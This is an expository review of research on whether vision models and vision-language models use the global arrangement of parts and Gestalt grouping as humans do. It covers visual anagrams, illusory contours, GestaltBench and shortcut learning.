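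Jarvers and Neumann (2023) summarise the results in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*. People recognised the Frankensteins less well than the original silhouettes, while the networks did equally well on both. This held for a ResNet trained on painting-style images to rely more on shape, for vision transformers, and for CORnet, a network with feedback connections modelled on the brain. When Baker and Elder instead moved the two halves apart, both people and networks did worse, presumably because the cut added new straight edges. Both also did worse when the silhouettes were upside down. People's performance dropped less on the Frankensteins than on the originals, as one would expect if turning an animal over mainly disrupts the use of its overall arrangement. The networks' performance showed no such difference.

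Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, so the test may barely disturb the arrangement of an animal seen from the front or from above. This would make the effect smaller, but it cannot explain why only the people did worse, because people and networks saw the same silhouettes. A more serious limit is that flipping preserves the vertical order of the parts. The head stays above the legs, so a network could use that relation and still do equally well on the Frankensteins.

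Jarvers and Neumann add that a network may use the arrangement of parts in photographs but fail to apply it to silhouettes, which look unlike anything in its training data. York University, where Elder works, announced that convolutional networks "don't see objects the way humans do". The experiment supports this claim for silhouettes, but photographs would have to be tested separately.

Jarvers and Neumann also compared networks' internal responses to photographs with their responses to silhouettes whose local or global shape was degraded. Plain convolutional networks, in which each layer passes its output only to the next, showed no sign of combining shape across the object. Other networks had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, or recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the same layer or an earlier one. The middle layers of these networks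 were weakly sensitive to global shape, but the later layers largely discarded this information.

That would explain why Baker and Elder found no such sensitivity in the answers of similar networks. It also resembles the finding by Hermann and colleagues that ResNet-50 carries more information about shape than its answers show. But networks with residual connections tend to be deeper than those without, so the connections may not be the cause.

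### One set of patches, two animals

In all these experiments, the rearranged object has no correct label of its own. A network that still labels it "camel" may be insensitive to the arrangement, or it may have detected the change but still ranked "camel" above the other labels. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using pairs of images that contain the same sixteen patches but show two different animals.

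They made the images with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time, guided by a written description. For a wolf and an elephant, the procedure works like this:

1. The program starts with a square of random noise, divides it into a 4 by 4 grid of patches, and chooses a random rearrangement of them.
2. The diffusion model estimates which noise to remove to make the square look more like a wolf.
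3. The program rearranges the patches, and the model estimates which noise to remove to make this version look more like an elephant.
4. The program moves the second estimate back to the original arrangement, combines it with the first and removes a little noise accordingly.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a clear picture is left, which is a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

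The finished image is 256 pixels wide, so each patch is 64 pixels wide. The description specifies a painting with a simple black paint texture on a grey background, so that the animal can't be identified by its surface. The nine animals are bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. Each ordered pair of different animals appears once, which makes 9 × 8 = 72 pairs.

A model's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it names both animals correctly. Random guessing among nine animals would score 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2 percent.

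Scoring the two images jointly matters because a classifier can do quite well on single images without using the arrangement. Suppose it adds up evidence from separate patches, and one patch contains something like a trunk. It answers "elephant" for both arrangements and is right for one of them. Its Configural Shape Score is 0, lower than for guessing, because a classifier that ignores the arrangement always gives the same answer for the same patches.

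The test only works for models that have not trained on these pairs. In each pair, most grid positions hold different patches in the two arrangements, so a model that had memorised the images could tell which animal was shown from a single position. The task would then have a globality degree of about 1. Models that have never seen the images have to recognise the animals instead.

### The scores of 86 models

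Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The scores ranged from almost nothing to more than three quarters, as these examples show.

| Model | Main training | Pairs correct, of 72 | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, patches 33 pixels wide | category labels | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | category labels | 12 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | category labels | 17 | 23.6% |
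| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | images with text | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP, G/14 | images with text | 56 | 77.8% |

Two of the models are ViT-B/16s, vision transformers of a standard size with input patches 16 pixels wide. One was trained on ImageNet's category labels and the other, SigLIP, on images paired with text. They classify ImageNet photographs about equally well (76.4 and 75.0 percent), but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagram pairs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model can use the arrangement of parts.

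Doshi and colleagues also tested people, who saw each of the 144 images for 750 milliseconds, followed by noise, and then chose one of nine icons. The researchers report that the best models came close to the human score, but they show that score only as a line on a chart, so it is hard to say how close.

Across all 86 models, the Configural Shape Score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, the preference for shape over texture when the two conflict. Each measure therefore accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the other. This comparison used a version of shape bias that also counts how often a model names the shape at all. Three methods known to raise shape bias had little effect on the Configural Shape Score: training on painting-style images, training against adversarial attacks, and letting only the most active units in each layer respond.

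Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) had found a similar result with an earlier measure. *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* compared a network's internal response to a photograph with its response to altered versions. Their index rises if the response stays the same when the image is moved, turned or resized, and falls if it stays the same when the patches are shuffled. Training ResNet-50 on painting-style images greatly increases its shape bias, but raised its index only from 0.242 to 0.250. This index is harder to interpret than the anagram score because reacting to rotation can also lower it, and that is unrelated to whether a network ignores the arrangement of the patches.

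The anagram score also predicted other results better than shape bias did. It had a correlation of 0.81 with resistance to image noise, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and 0.76 with reliance on the object over the background, compared with 0.32. Using the arrangement of parts may make models more reliable, but the highest-scoring models were also trained on larger and more varied sets of images, which could improve all of these results.

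### Recognising a painting or using its arrangement

A model may score low because it ignores the arrangement or because it is bad at recognising animals in black paint. If a model recognised each image independently with a probability of 49 percent, it would solve about 24 percent of the pairs, the same as the ViT-B/16 trained on labels. At 88 percent, it would solve about 78 percent, the same as SigLIP. The ViT-B/16 could therefore score lower than SigLIP without ignoring the arrangement.

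The two ViT-B/16 models differ in more than how they use the arrangement of parts. One was trained on labeled photographs, while the other, SigLIP, was trained on web images, which include many paintings and drawings. The researchers also obtained the models' answers differently. They combined the scores of the relevant ImageNet categories for the model trained on labels, and compared the image with written category names for SigLIP.

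Doshi and colleagues reply that even models with low scores can recognise single anagram images. That helps, but a model that recognised half of them would fit either explanation. The errors would be more informative, because a model that relies on the patches should often classify the wolf made of elephant patches as an elephant, while one that is merely confused by the paint should spread its errors over all the animals.

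Another of their experiments gives better evidence. They measured how similar a model's internal responses were for three kinds of image pair:

- the same patches showing different animals
- different patches showing different animals
- different patches showing the same animal

In EVA-CLIP's early layers, images with the same patches were the most similar. By the last layers, only the animal mattered. In every layer of ResNet-50, sharing patches mattered more than showing the same animal, so a wolf remained more similar to an elephant made of the same patches than to another wolf. The difference in how the models gave their answers can't explain this result, because the comparison requires no category names. Across all models, those with higher Configural Shape Scores tended to be less affected by shared patches (r = −0.70) and more affected by the animal (r = 0.80).

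With only 72 pairs, each pair accounts for 1.4 percentage points of a model's score, so Doshi and colleagues made a second set of 1,440 pairs. The scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.99, so the ranking of the models is not due to the particular pairs in the first set.

### Patches and seams

Each patch in an anagram is a quarter of the image's width, so it may contain an eye, part of a limb or a long piece of contour. The patch must fit into both animals, so the same black curve might be a wolf's back in one image and an elephant's trunk in the other. A model that recognizes both animals has to interpret the curve by what surrounds it. This is close to Wertheimer's claim that what happens in a part depends on the whole, except that the surroundings the model uses need not be the whole animal.

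Rearranging patches also creates new local evidence. Wherever two patches meet, their contours join into shapes that exist in only one of the two images, such as an ear with its left half in one patch and its right half in another. A model could recognise the animal from these shapes without relating distant parts.

Doshi and colleagues use BagNets, which score small patches separately, to rule this out. The three BagNets solved only 2, 1 and 4 of the 72 pairs. They certainly had access to the joins, since about three quarters of all 33-pixel-wide squares in a 224-pixel-wide image cross at least one join. Their failure is good evidence that joins of that size are not enough, if BagNets can recognise animals painted in this style at all.

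But 33 pixels is only about half the width of an anagram patch, and two neighbouring patches cover 128 by 64 pixels, enough for a whole head. A model that recognised heads across a single seam could solve many pairs that a BagNet cannot, even though it would relate only two parts and ignore the rest of the animal. To find out how much of an animal the best models need, one could test networks restricted to regions 65, 100 or 130 pixels wide, or show models only part of each anagram.

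The patches in the two images of a pair are also only approximately the same. Before testing, the researchers cropped 16 pixels from every side of each image, reducing it from 256 to 224 pixels. A patch in the corner of one image therefore loses part of its contents, while the same patch stays whole if it is in the middle of the other. In their formal description, the researchers only move the patches, but they also mention rotating them when they discuss BagNets. Any rotation would change the directions of edges inside a patch, giving a network another local clue. Neither problem is likely to explain the gap between 4 pairs and 56.

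Even with perfect matching, the wolf and the elephant would differ in some image statistics. Chubb and Yellott's theorem guarantees that two different images have different counts of pixel pairs at some distance. The anagrams match the contents of each patch, so statistics computed within a patch agree, but statistics that span more than one patch can differ. The score therefore measures whether a model uses relations between patches of this size, but not whether it represents those relations as a layout or as long-range statistics.

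### How far "long-range" attention reaches

Doshi and colleagues also tried to find out how far apart the related parts are. They used DINOv2-B/14, which divides a 224-pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of input patches, each 14 pixels wide and much smaller than the anagram patches. They restricted attention, the operation by which input patches exchange information, in one layer at a time. Each input patch could receive information only from patches within one or two steps in one condition, and only from patches further away in the other. The extra vector that produces the final answer could still receive information from everywhere.

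Each number below is the distance in steps from the input patch X. Steps go across or down but not diagonally, and the diagram leaves out everything more than three steps away.

```
.  .  .  3  .  .  .
.  .  3  2  3  .  .
.  3  2  1  2  3  .
3  2  1  X  1  2  3
.  3  2  1  2  3  .
.  .  3  2  3  .  .
.  .  .  3  .  .  .
```

The Configural Shape Score dropped sharply when patches could only use their near neighbours, most of all in the middle layers, but hardly changed when they could only use patches beyond that range. Restricting patches to near neighbours lowered the score less in the ViT-B/16 trained on labels, which has a low score. The researchers conclude that "long-range" interactions are necessary and sufficient for a high score.

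Long-range here means three steps or more. The nearest input patches at that range are centred only about 31 pixels from the centre of X, or 42 pixels if they lie in the same row or column, and an anagram patch is 64 pixels wide. Each of the four anagram patches in the middle of the image contains a complete 4 by 4 block of input patches, and every input patch in such a block is at long range from at least five others in it. The restriction therefore also cuts connections inside a single anagram patch. The score might drop partly because the model fails to interpret individual anagram patches, and not only because it fails to relate them to one another.

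The two conditions are also badly balanced. Of the 256 input patches, at most 13 lie within two steps of X, counting X itself. Restricting attention to near neighbours removes about 95 percent of X's possible sources of information, while excluding them removes about 5 percent, so it is unsurprising that the restriction does more damage. A fairer comparison would leave each patch 13 sources in both conditions, either all near or all far. Increasing the range step by step to 64 pixels and beyond would also show whether the score recovers once attention can reach the next anagram patch.

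These problems affect the claim about distance more than the claim about layers. Removing the same number of sources in each layer does the most harm in the middle layers, so something important for this task seems to happen there. A second experiment restricted attention in all layers before or after a given one, and the middle layers again mattered most in all four sizes of DINOv2.

*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) separates the information in a model's responses about each patch's position from the information about its content. In models with high scores, the information about position stays intact into deeper layers, while the information about content increasingly reflects the surroundings. When the researchers removed the influence of the surroundings in the middle layers, the score collapsed. Compared with the evidence about distance, these findings fit better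 with the idea that high-scoring models use the layout, because a model needs both kinds of information to relate parts.

### Training a network to use arrangement

Baker and colleagues suspected in 2020 that convolutional networks would not learn spatial relations among parts if any local contour feature could solve the task. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, designed a task that local features could not solve. Their images were patterns of handwritten letters. In the local task, each class had its own set of letters, and the arrangement was the same for all classes. In the configural task, all classes had the same letters, and each class had its own arrangement.

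The researchers trained networks on between 4 and 20 classes and tested them on four other classes. The network had to match a given pattern to one of four options, even though the pattern had been rotated or resized. Networks trained on only four classes did poorly on the configural task, but performance soon reached its best level as the number of classes grew. Patterns made of letters the networks had never seen did not reduce accuracy on this task, but they reduced it considerably on the local task.

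This is strong evidence that the networks had learned something about the arrangement that did not depend on which letters formed it. The letters behaved like the elements in Pomerantz's Type P patterns, where only position matters. A feedforward network, which has no recurrent connections, did as well as a recurrent one, so the weak effect that Jarvers and Neumann found in recurrent networks does not mean that recurrence is necessary.

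Jang and colleagues also trained networks on patterns in which both the letters and their arrangement identified the class. When tested on each cue separately, the networks did better with the arrangement. This is the opposite of what one would expect if networks always relied more on local features. However, the task favored the arrangement, because rotating and resizing a pattern changes the pixels of each letter a great deal but leaves the relative positions of the letters much the same.

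The local task was less purely local than intended. A network could recognise a class by the letter M or by the M's position relative to the other three letters, and networks trained on this task also had some success on the configural task. Although the patterns were made to separate the two cues, keeping the arrangement constant did not stop networks from learning it, so the researchers had to shuffle the letters' positions during training and testing.

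The anagram results suggest that training on ordinary images can also lead a model to use the arrangement of parts. Doshi and colleagues credit training methods that make a model relate small parts of an image to the whole. DINOv2, for example, trains a network that sees small crops of an image to match the output of another network that sees larger crops. In language-based training, the model matches an image with a text that describes all of it. Training a model to fill in missing pixels did not by itself produce the same change from patches to whole animals in the middle layers.

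This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in size, training images, and how they encode position. The ViT-B/16 that solved 17 pairs assigns each input patch a learned set of numbers for its place in the grid. A version in which attention depends on the distance and direction between patches solved 28 pairs, and one with a related method called rotary position embedding solved 37. All three learned from category labels. The 2026 study's summary that supervised vision transformers "fail" at configural processing is therefore too strong, since changing how the model encodes position was enough for one of them to solve half of the pairs.

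## Grouping and completing fragments

An anagram already contains the wolf's contour, and a model only has to use the order of the patches that make it up. Gestalt psychologists were also interested in figures with parts missing, such as a triangle without sides. To recognise such a figure, a viewer must work out which fragments belong together and what lies between them. A model could pass the anagram test and still fail at this, for instance if it relates parts only when an unbroken contour joins them.

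### Grouping laws, figure and ground

Wertheimer and his successors described regularities in how people group the elements of a picture. These are the best-known "Gestalt laws":

| Law | People group elements that | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | are close together | oo oo oo looks like three pairs |
| Similarity | look alike | ooxxooxx looks like pairs of the same letter |
| Good continuation | follow a smooth line | an X looks like two crossing lines, not two V's that touch |
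| Closure | together enclose an area | a ring with a few gaps looks like a circle, not separate arcs |

People also divide a picture into figure and ground. The figure seems to have a shape and lie in front, while the ground seems to continue behind it, as a white wall does behind a black cat. *Directional organization and shape formation* lists the conditions under which Edgar Rubin found that a region looks like the figure, including when it is surrounded, symmetrical or convex.

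The Kanizsa triangle involves both grouping and the separation of figure from ground. Three black discs, each with a wedge cut out, sit at the corners of an imaginary triangle with their cuts facing inwards. People see a white triangle on top of three whole discs, and its edges seem to run across the blank paper between them. If the discs are turned so that the cuts no longer line up, the triangle disappears.

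Psychologists call the perception of these illusory edges modal completion. In amodal completion, people perceive a partly hidden object as continuing behind whatever covers it, so a cat behind a table leg looks like one cat and not two halves. The Kanizsa triangle involves both, because the triangle's edges are illusory and the discs seem to continue behind it.

### Closure as similar internal activity

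Image classifiers have no label for an illusory triangle, so early studies tested indirectly whether networks complete the shape. In 2018 Baker and colleagues trained a new output for AlexNet to distinguish fat rectangles from thin ones. The network also classified illusory rectangles correctly. They then added random noise to the images and measured which pixels affected the answer. Pixels along the illusory edges affect people's answers, but they had no detectable effect on the network's.

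Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, objected that illusory edges should appear in a network's internal activity, which the noise method does not measure. They compared a convolutional network's responses to a complete triangle, to three corners aligned as a triangle, and to three corners turned out of alignment. Their measure was

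closure = similarity(aligned, complete) − similarity(disordered, complete)

If the two similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, closure is 0.2. The complete triangle always had a different rotation and position from the fragments, so shared pixels could not produce the effect. In a network trained on photographs, closure increased as the gaps shrank from 95 to 50 percent of each side. Networks trained on random noise, or on photographs with their pixels shuffled, showed no closure.

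A positive score means that the aligned corners resemble a triangle more than the disordered ones do. A network can get a positive score without filling in any sides. Even an untrained network, which had learned nothing about triangles, showed a weak effect, so part of the score must come from a simpler resemblance between the images.

Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, tested 16 networks with displays like those used to study configural superiority, in which adding the same element to two figures makes them easier for people to tell apart. They measured whether the addition also made a network's responses to the two figures more different. It did for simple dot patterns in the output layer of most convolutional networks trained on labels, and proximity had the largest effect, as in people. In the middle layers, the addition made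 the responses more alike.

The results for line figures were less human-like. Of the five sets with the strongest effects in people, only three produced consistent effects in these networks. Familiarity with triangles does not seem to explain the successes, because most networks responded similarly when Biscione and Bowers replaced the triangles with unfamiliar shapes. But the effects weakened, and some reversed, under a similarity measure that excludes response strength. Been Kim and colleagues had used that kind of measure, so whether a network "groups" can depend on how researchers compare its activity.

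### Masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct the hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. This training might well encourage the network to complete fragments. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) examined a vision transformer trained this way. They reduced its activity at each position to three numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and displayed the three numbers as a colour.

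In a Kanizsa figure, the area of the illusory triangle differed in colour from its surroundings, but not when the discs were misaligned. The gaps between dots along a curve took on much the same colour as the dots. Two clusters of squares took on different colours. Where a convex and a concave region shared a border, the activity generally marked the convex one as the figure, as people do.

These few pictures are suggestive, but Li and colleagues do not report how often the patterns occur. For the Kanizsa figures, they show certain attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer). A transformer of this size has 144 heads, so one may separate the triangle from its background by chance.

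Their second experiment has more data but does not test grouping directly, as they acknowledge. A model receives a photograph and two scrambled versions, which have similar Gram matrices and therefore similar local patterns. The model's choice of odd one out is the image for which its final response differs most from its responses to the other two. Most networks trained on category labels did worse on this test than the 32 human participants, who saw each set for 800 milliseconds, and masked autoencoders did better. One masked autoencoder scored 69.8 percent after further training on labels, but silencing its weaker responses in some layers raised this to 94.6 percent.

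A model might pass this test without using the layout. To save computing time, Li and colleagues ran only 10 steps, instead of 100, to make each scrambled image. The process starts from noise, so leftover noise may distinguish the scrambled images from the photograph. Early layers of transformers trained on labels scored almost 100 percent, which is consistent with detecting leftover noise. But a transformer can relate distant patches even in its early layers, so those layers could also have used the layout. Li and colleagues call the link between their two experiments correlational.

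### Human-like errors

Another criterion for human-like grouping is whether a model makes the same mistakes as people. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, scored 45 models on four tasks against data from earlier studies. Fifteen were image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, and 30 were models that answer in text, such as GPT-5.5.

| Task | Test images | Human reference |
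|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a black silhouette | 80 | answers from ten people |
| Choose the odd colour out of three | 120 | colour judgements from 20 people |
| Count the colours in a scatterplot | 40 | a published limit of 6 to 12 colours |
| Choose the odd object out of three | 500 | the most common human choice |

Athreya and Malladi classify the silhouettes as a test of closure and the other tasks as tests of similarity. But a filled silhouette already has an unbroken outline, so the viewer doesn't have to complete it. Choosing the odd colour among three numbered swatches requires comparing colours, not building a whole from them. The battery therefore provides little evidence about completing fragments, but its silhouette task shows that accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a model makes human-like errors.

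The measure for errors is error consistency, or κ. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model and a person each name 80 percent of the silhouettes correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent, so they would agree on 68 percent. If they actually agree on 84 percent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The table shows some of the results.

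| Observer | Correct names | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Masked autoencoder | 38.8% | 0.188 |

SigLIP, which also had one of the highest Configural Shape Scores, named more silhouettes correctly than people did but had difficulty with different ones. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with one another. With 80 silhouettes the estimates are rough, so small differences between models mean little.

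The masked autoencoder did poorly on both measures, even though the same type of network had seemed to separate a Kanizsa triangle from its background. These results are compatible because internal activity can distinguish a region without containing what is needed to name an object. Athreya and Malladi also used a simple naming method, which assigned each silhouette to the category whose average response was closest to the encoder's response to that silhouette. A more flexible method might have found more information about shape.

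### GestaltBench

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 multimodal language models, also called vision-language models, on 2,813 images in 12 families. Each image contains a word, phrase, animal, person or other target in a form that is hard to see, and a model succeeds only if it names the target correctly. The table gives the percentage of targets recognised in five of the families and the average over all 12.

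| Target | People | GPT-4o | GLM-5V-Turbo | Best of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal in black and white patches | 71 | 83 | 88 | 88 |
| Animal drawn with typed characters | 69 | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| Figure in a field of coloured dots | 66 | 46 | 40 | 47 |
| Word hidden in a scene | 83 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 80 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| All 12 families | 66 | 22 | 30 | 30 |

The models recognised 78 percent of ordinary animal photographs on average, so their failures did not come from an inability to name animals. The prompts also gave them guidance. For typed characters, the prompt told them to ignore the individual characters and look at the overall shape as if from a distance. For hidden words, it told them that parts of the scene also formed letters. In one hidden-word image, white ornaments on a park bench spell "Faith". GPT-4o read the word, while GLM-5V-Turbo described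 seven ornate objects.

That image is much like Navon's compound letters, with ornaments at the lower level and letters at the upper one. GLM-5V-Turbo's answer is correct about the ornaments, so its failure on such images is better evidence of a problem with wholes than a wrong answer about a blurred or damaged picture would be.

The human scores come from only seven people, who each answered 60 questions. Pu and colleagues had also removed images whose targets people could not recognise, which favours the humans. They kept only 40 percent of the typed-character images but 98.5 percent of the hidden words, so this selection cannot explain the largest gaps. When three of the models answered the same 60 questions as two of the people, the models scored 18 to 30 percent and the people scored 67 percent. None of the 11 models was among the strongest available when the benchmark appeared, so the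 scores do not show the limits of current models.

Giving the correct name can also require more than grouping. Some families depend on knowing Chinese idioms, reading mirrored text or identifying a public figure from an abstract portrait. With a portrait, a model may assemble the face correctly but fail to identify the person.

A model can also name an image correctly without assembling the whole. Every model did better on the black and white animals than on the typed ones, though both sets come from the same collection of photographs. GLM-5V-Turbo scored 0 percent on the typed animals and 88 percent on the black and white ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that the black and white version preserves the global outline and removes distracting texture. But it may also preserve an ear, a muzzle or a zebra's stripes, and a model that recognised these would score just as well.

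### Laws that overlap

The classic laws overlap and differ between accounts, so Pu and colleagues did not organise their benchmark by them. For example, the dots in a ring of identical dots are close together, look alike, follow a smooth curve and enclose an area, so all four laws in the table above predict that people will see a ring. If a network treats the dots as a unit, the result does not show which relation it used. To find out, an experimenter has to vary one relation while holding the others constant, as Biscione and Bowers tried to do with their dot patterns.

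Researchers have also given the laws different meanings. In the studies above, "closure" covers three corners with gaps between them, the illusory surface of a Kanizsa triangle, and a solid silhouette with no gaps. Researchers who claim that networks "have closure" therefore need to specify which images and which measure they used.

The replacement categories in *GestaltBench* describe how a viewer is supposed to reach the target. In "emergence", scattered elements form a whole, and in "reification", the viewer supplies missing form. "Invariance" means recognising the same thing after a transformation, and "multistability" means an image has competing interpretations. These categories overlap too. The word on the park bench emerges from scattered ornaments, but Pu and colleagues place it under multistability because it competes with the scene.

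The categories do not separate the models' abilities well either. Both kinds of re-encoded animal belong to the emergence category, but the models averaged 14 percent on one and 77 percent on the other, a gap twice as large as the largest gap between the averages of the four categories. The ranking of models also changed from family to family, with an average correlation of only 0.16. These results are hard to explain by a single ability to turn local cues into global percepts.

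### Aligned edges

A short line fragment shows which way a contour runs, so a viewer can look for another fragment that continues it. *A sub-Riemannian model of the visual cortex with frequency and phase* describes experiments by Field and colleagues in which people grouped fragments much better when their directions followed a smooth curve. Such grouping may require only comparisons between neighbouring fragments. A chain of these comparisons could trace a large outline, just as networks solved the loops and mazes step by step.

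*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the direction of fragments matters. The researchers drew the outlines of everyday objects with short line segments or round dots, and varied the number of fragments. Fifty people chose among 12 categories after seeing each image for 200 milliseconds. They were still right about half the time with 35 percent of the fragments.

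Most of the 1,038 models did much worse than people, even with an output newly trained for this task. GPT-4o came close to human accuracy without special training. Both people and models did better with segments than with dots, and the advantage was larger in models trained on more images. Aligned edges therefore account for part of the models' success, but people rely on them too, so using this cue does not make a model's grouping less human-like.

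GPT-4o's performance also depended heavily on the fragments. It did almost as well as people when the fragments lay along an object's contour, but it recognised only 5 percent of the words in *GestaltBench* whose letters were made of objects in a scene.

Salvatella, Farndale Wright and Clayton (2026), in *Seeing what is not there*, measured completion more directly. They trained networks to outline simple shapes and then tested them on Kanizsa-type figures. A network succeeded if the area it outlined almost exactly matched the illusory shape. The best of their main models found 27.8 percent of the shapes. A network that had also learned to complete partly covered shapes did better than one that had not, which suggests the two kinds of completion are related. Freezing the layers that had been trained on photographs raised the best score to 61.8 percent.

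But the discs and other surrounding figures showed 70 to 90 percent of each illusory outline. Even the best network found at most 14 percent of the shapes when 60 percent or less of the outline was showing, compared with 78.6 percent of them when 90 percent was showing. The networks completed outlines mostly when the gaps were short enough to bridge by extending the edges on either side.

### Famous figures

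A vision-language model may also have read about the Kanizsa triangle, so if it says it sees a triangle, it may be repeating what people report about a famous picture. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) found that many models reported illusions in images that merely resembled well-known ones, such as pictures of circles that really did differ in size.

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, made new drawings of 25 illusions and controls that should not produce them. In the Kanizsa control, the cuts in the discs faced outwards. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 still reported a triangle in 90 to 100 percent of cases, and Sonnet did so more often for the controls than for the real illusion. Sonnet's answer to the real figure is therefore not evidence that it completed the triangle.

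Memory does not explain every result. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. When Watanabe swapped the arrowheads, Sonnet switched its answer about which line looked longer. Its answer therefore depended on something in the picture, although Sonnet may have learned from written descriptions which arrowheads make a line look longer.

The networks that Salvatella and colleagues tested were trained on photographs and simple shapes, not on text about illusions. They also detected no illusory shapes in 123 control images, where four crosses replaced the discs of a Kanizsa square and people generally see no square. This is weak evidence that the networks distinguish real illusions from lookalikes, because the crosses showed only 20 to 40 percent of the square's outline. In that range, the best network also detected none of 300 illusory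 squares in ordinary Kanizsa-type figures.

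## Can local shortcuts be separated from global structure?

Whether evidence is local or global is a separate question from whether it is reliable. A model that reports a triangle whenever it sees notched discs is using a shortcut, because the rule works for the Kanizsa triangle but fails for a similar-looking figure. Many people describe texture bias in similar terms, saying that networks take local shortcuts and miss the global structure that would have served them better. In doing so, they treat the two questions as one.

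### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Only some possible rules fit the training images, and only some of those also work on new images from the same source. Shortcuts do both but, unlike the intended rule, fail when the source changes.

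Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used the figure's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new images with the same arrangement but performed at chance when location no longer indicated the answer, so it had learned to use location. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network's design would rule out this shortcut. That is probably too strong, since such networks can pick up position from the borders of the image.

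In Navon's notation, the network's rule is L(blob, frame), the position of a figure within the frame. Position is at the top of his hierarchy and the figure's shape is further down, so the network learned a global shortcut and not a more local feature.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the task were to sort pictures by where the figure is, location would be the intended solution and shape would be useless. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut can also depend on the model. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls an irrelevant association in the data a spurious correlation, and calls it a shortcut only when a model relies on it.

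### Local and global, sound and unsound

Real examples exist for all four combinations.

| | Fails when conditions change | Keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | copyright mark on horse photographs | surface of a field in an aerial photograph |
| **Global** | water around boats | arrangement of an animal's parts |

About a fifth of the horse images in PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs, have a watermark in the lower left corner, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how a winning entry in the PASCAL VOC competition recognised horses by this watermark, boats by water and trains by rails. Organisers and participants overlooked the watermark for years.

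That classifier used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising local features, rather than a deep network. A deep network tested alongside it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) responded mostly to the objects. But deep networks use local shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that did poorly on X-rays from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that in several of 20 ImageNet networks, some category scores responded strongly to Chinese watermarks. It also cites an average performance drop of 10.6 percent when such marks are added to the test images.

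Water in the background is global only in that it covers a large area of the image, since a small patch is enough to identify it. *Noise or Signal* (2020) measured how much networks depend on such backgrounds by comparing their accuracy when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from the same category or from a random one. It also found that networks could classify images from the background alone.

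A ploughed field has no characteristic outline, so it makes sense for networks for aerial photographs to rely on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* reports that networks for medical images relied more on colour, and cites a warning that pushing such networks towards shape may be counterproductive. The clearest example of a sound global cue is the arrangement of patches that distinguishes the wolf from the elephant in a visual anagram.

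### When two cues always agree

Suppose half the photographs in a collection show horses, and all the horse photographs, but no others, have a copyright mark. The horse's outline gives one bit of information about the label, which is enough to determine it. The mark gives the same bit, so the outline and the mark together still give only one bit.

A rule based on these two cues must answer for four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Four of them are right about every photograph in the collection:

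| Photograph | Outline only | Mark only | Either cue is enough | Both cues necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, mark | horse | horse | horse | horse |
| No horse, no mark | other | other | other | other |
| Horse, no mark | horse | other | horse | other |
| No horse, mark | other | horse | horse | other |

The rules disagree only in the last two rows, and the collection has no photographs of those kinds, so testing on more photographs like the ones it has cannot show which rule a classifier uses. If a classifier fails when the mark is removed from a horse photograph, it may rely on the mark alone or need both cues. To find out which, someone also has to add the mark to a picture without a horse.

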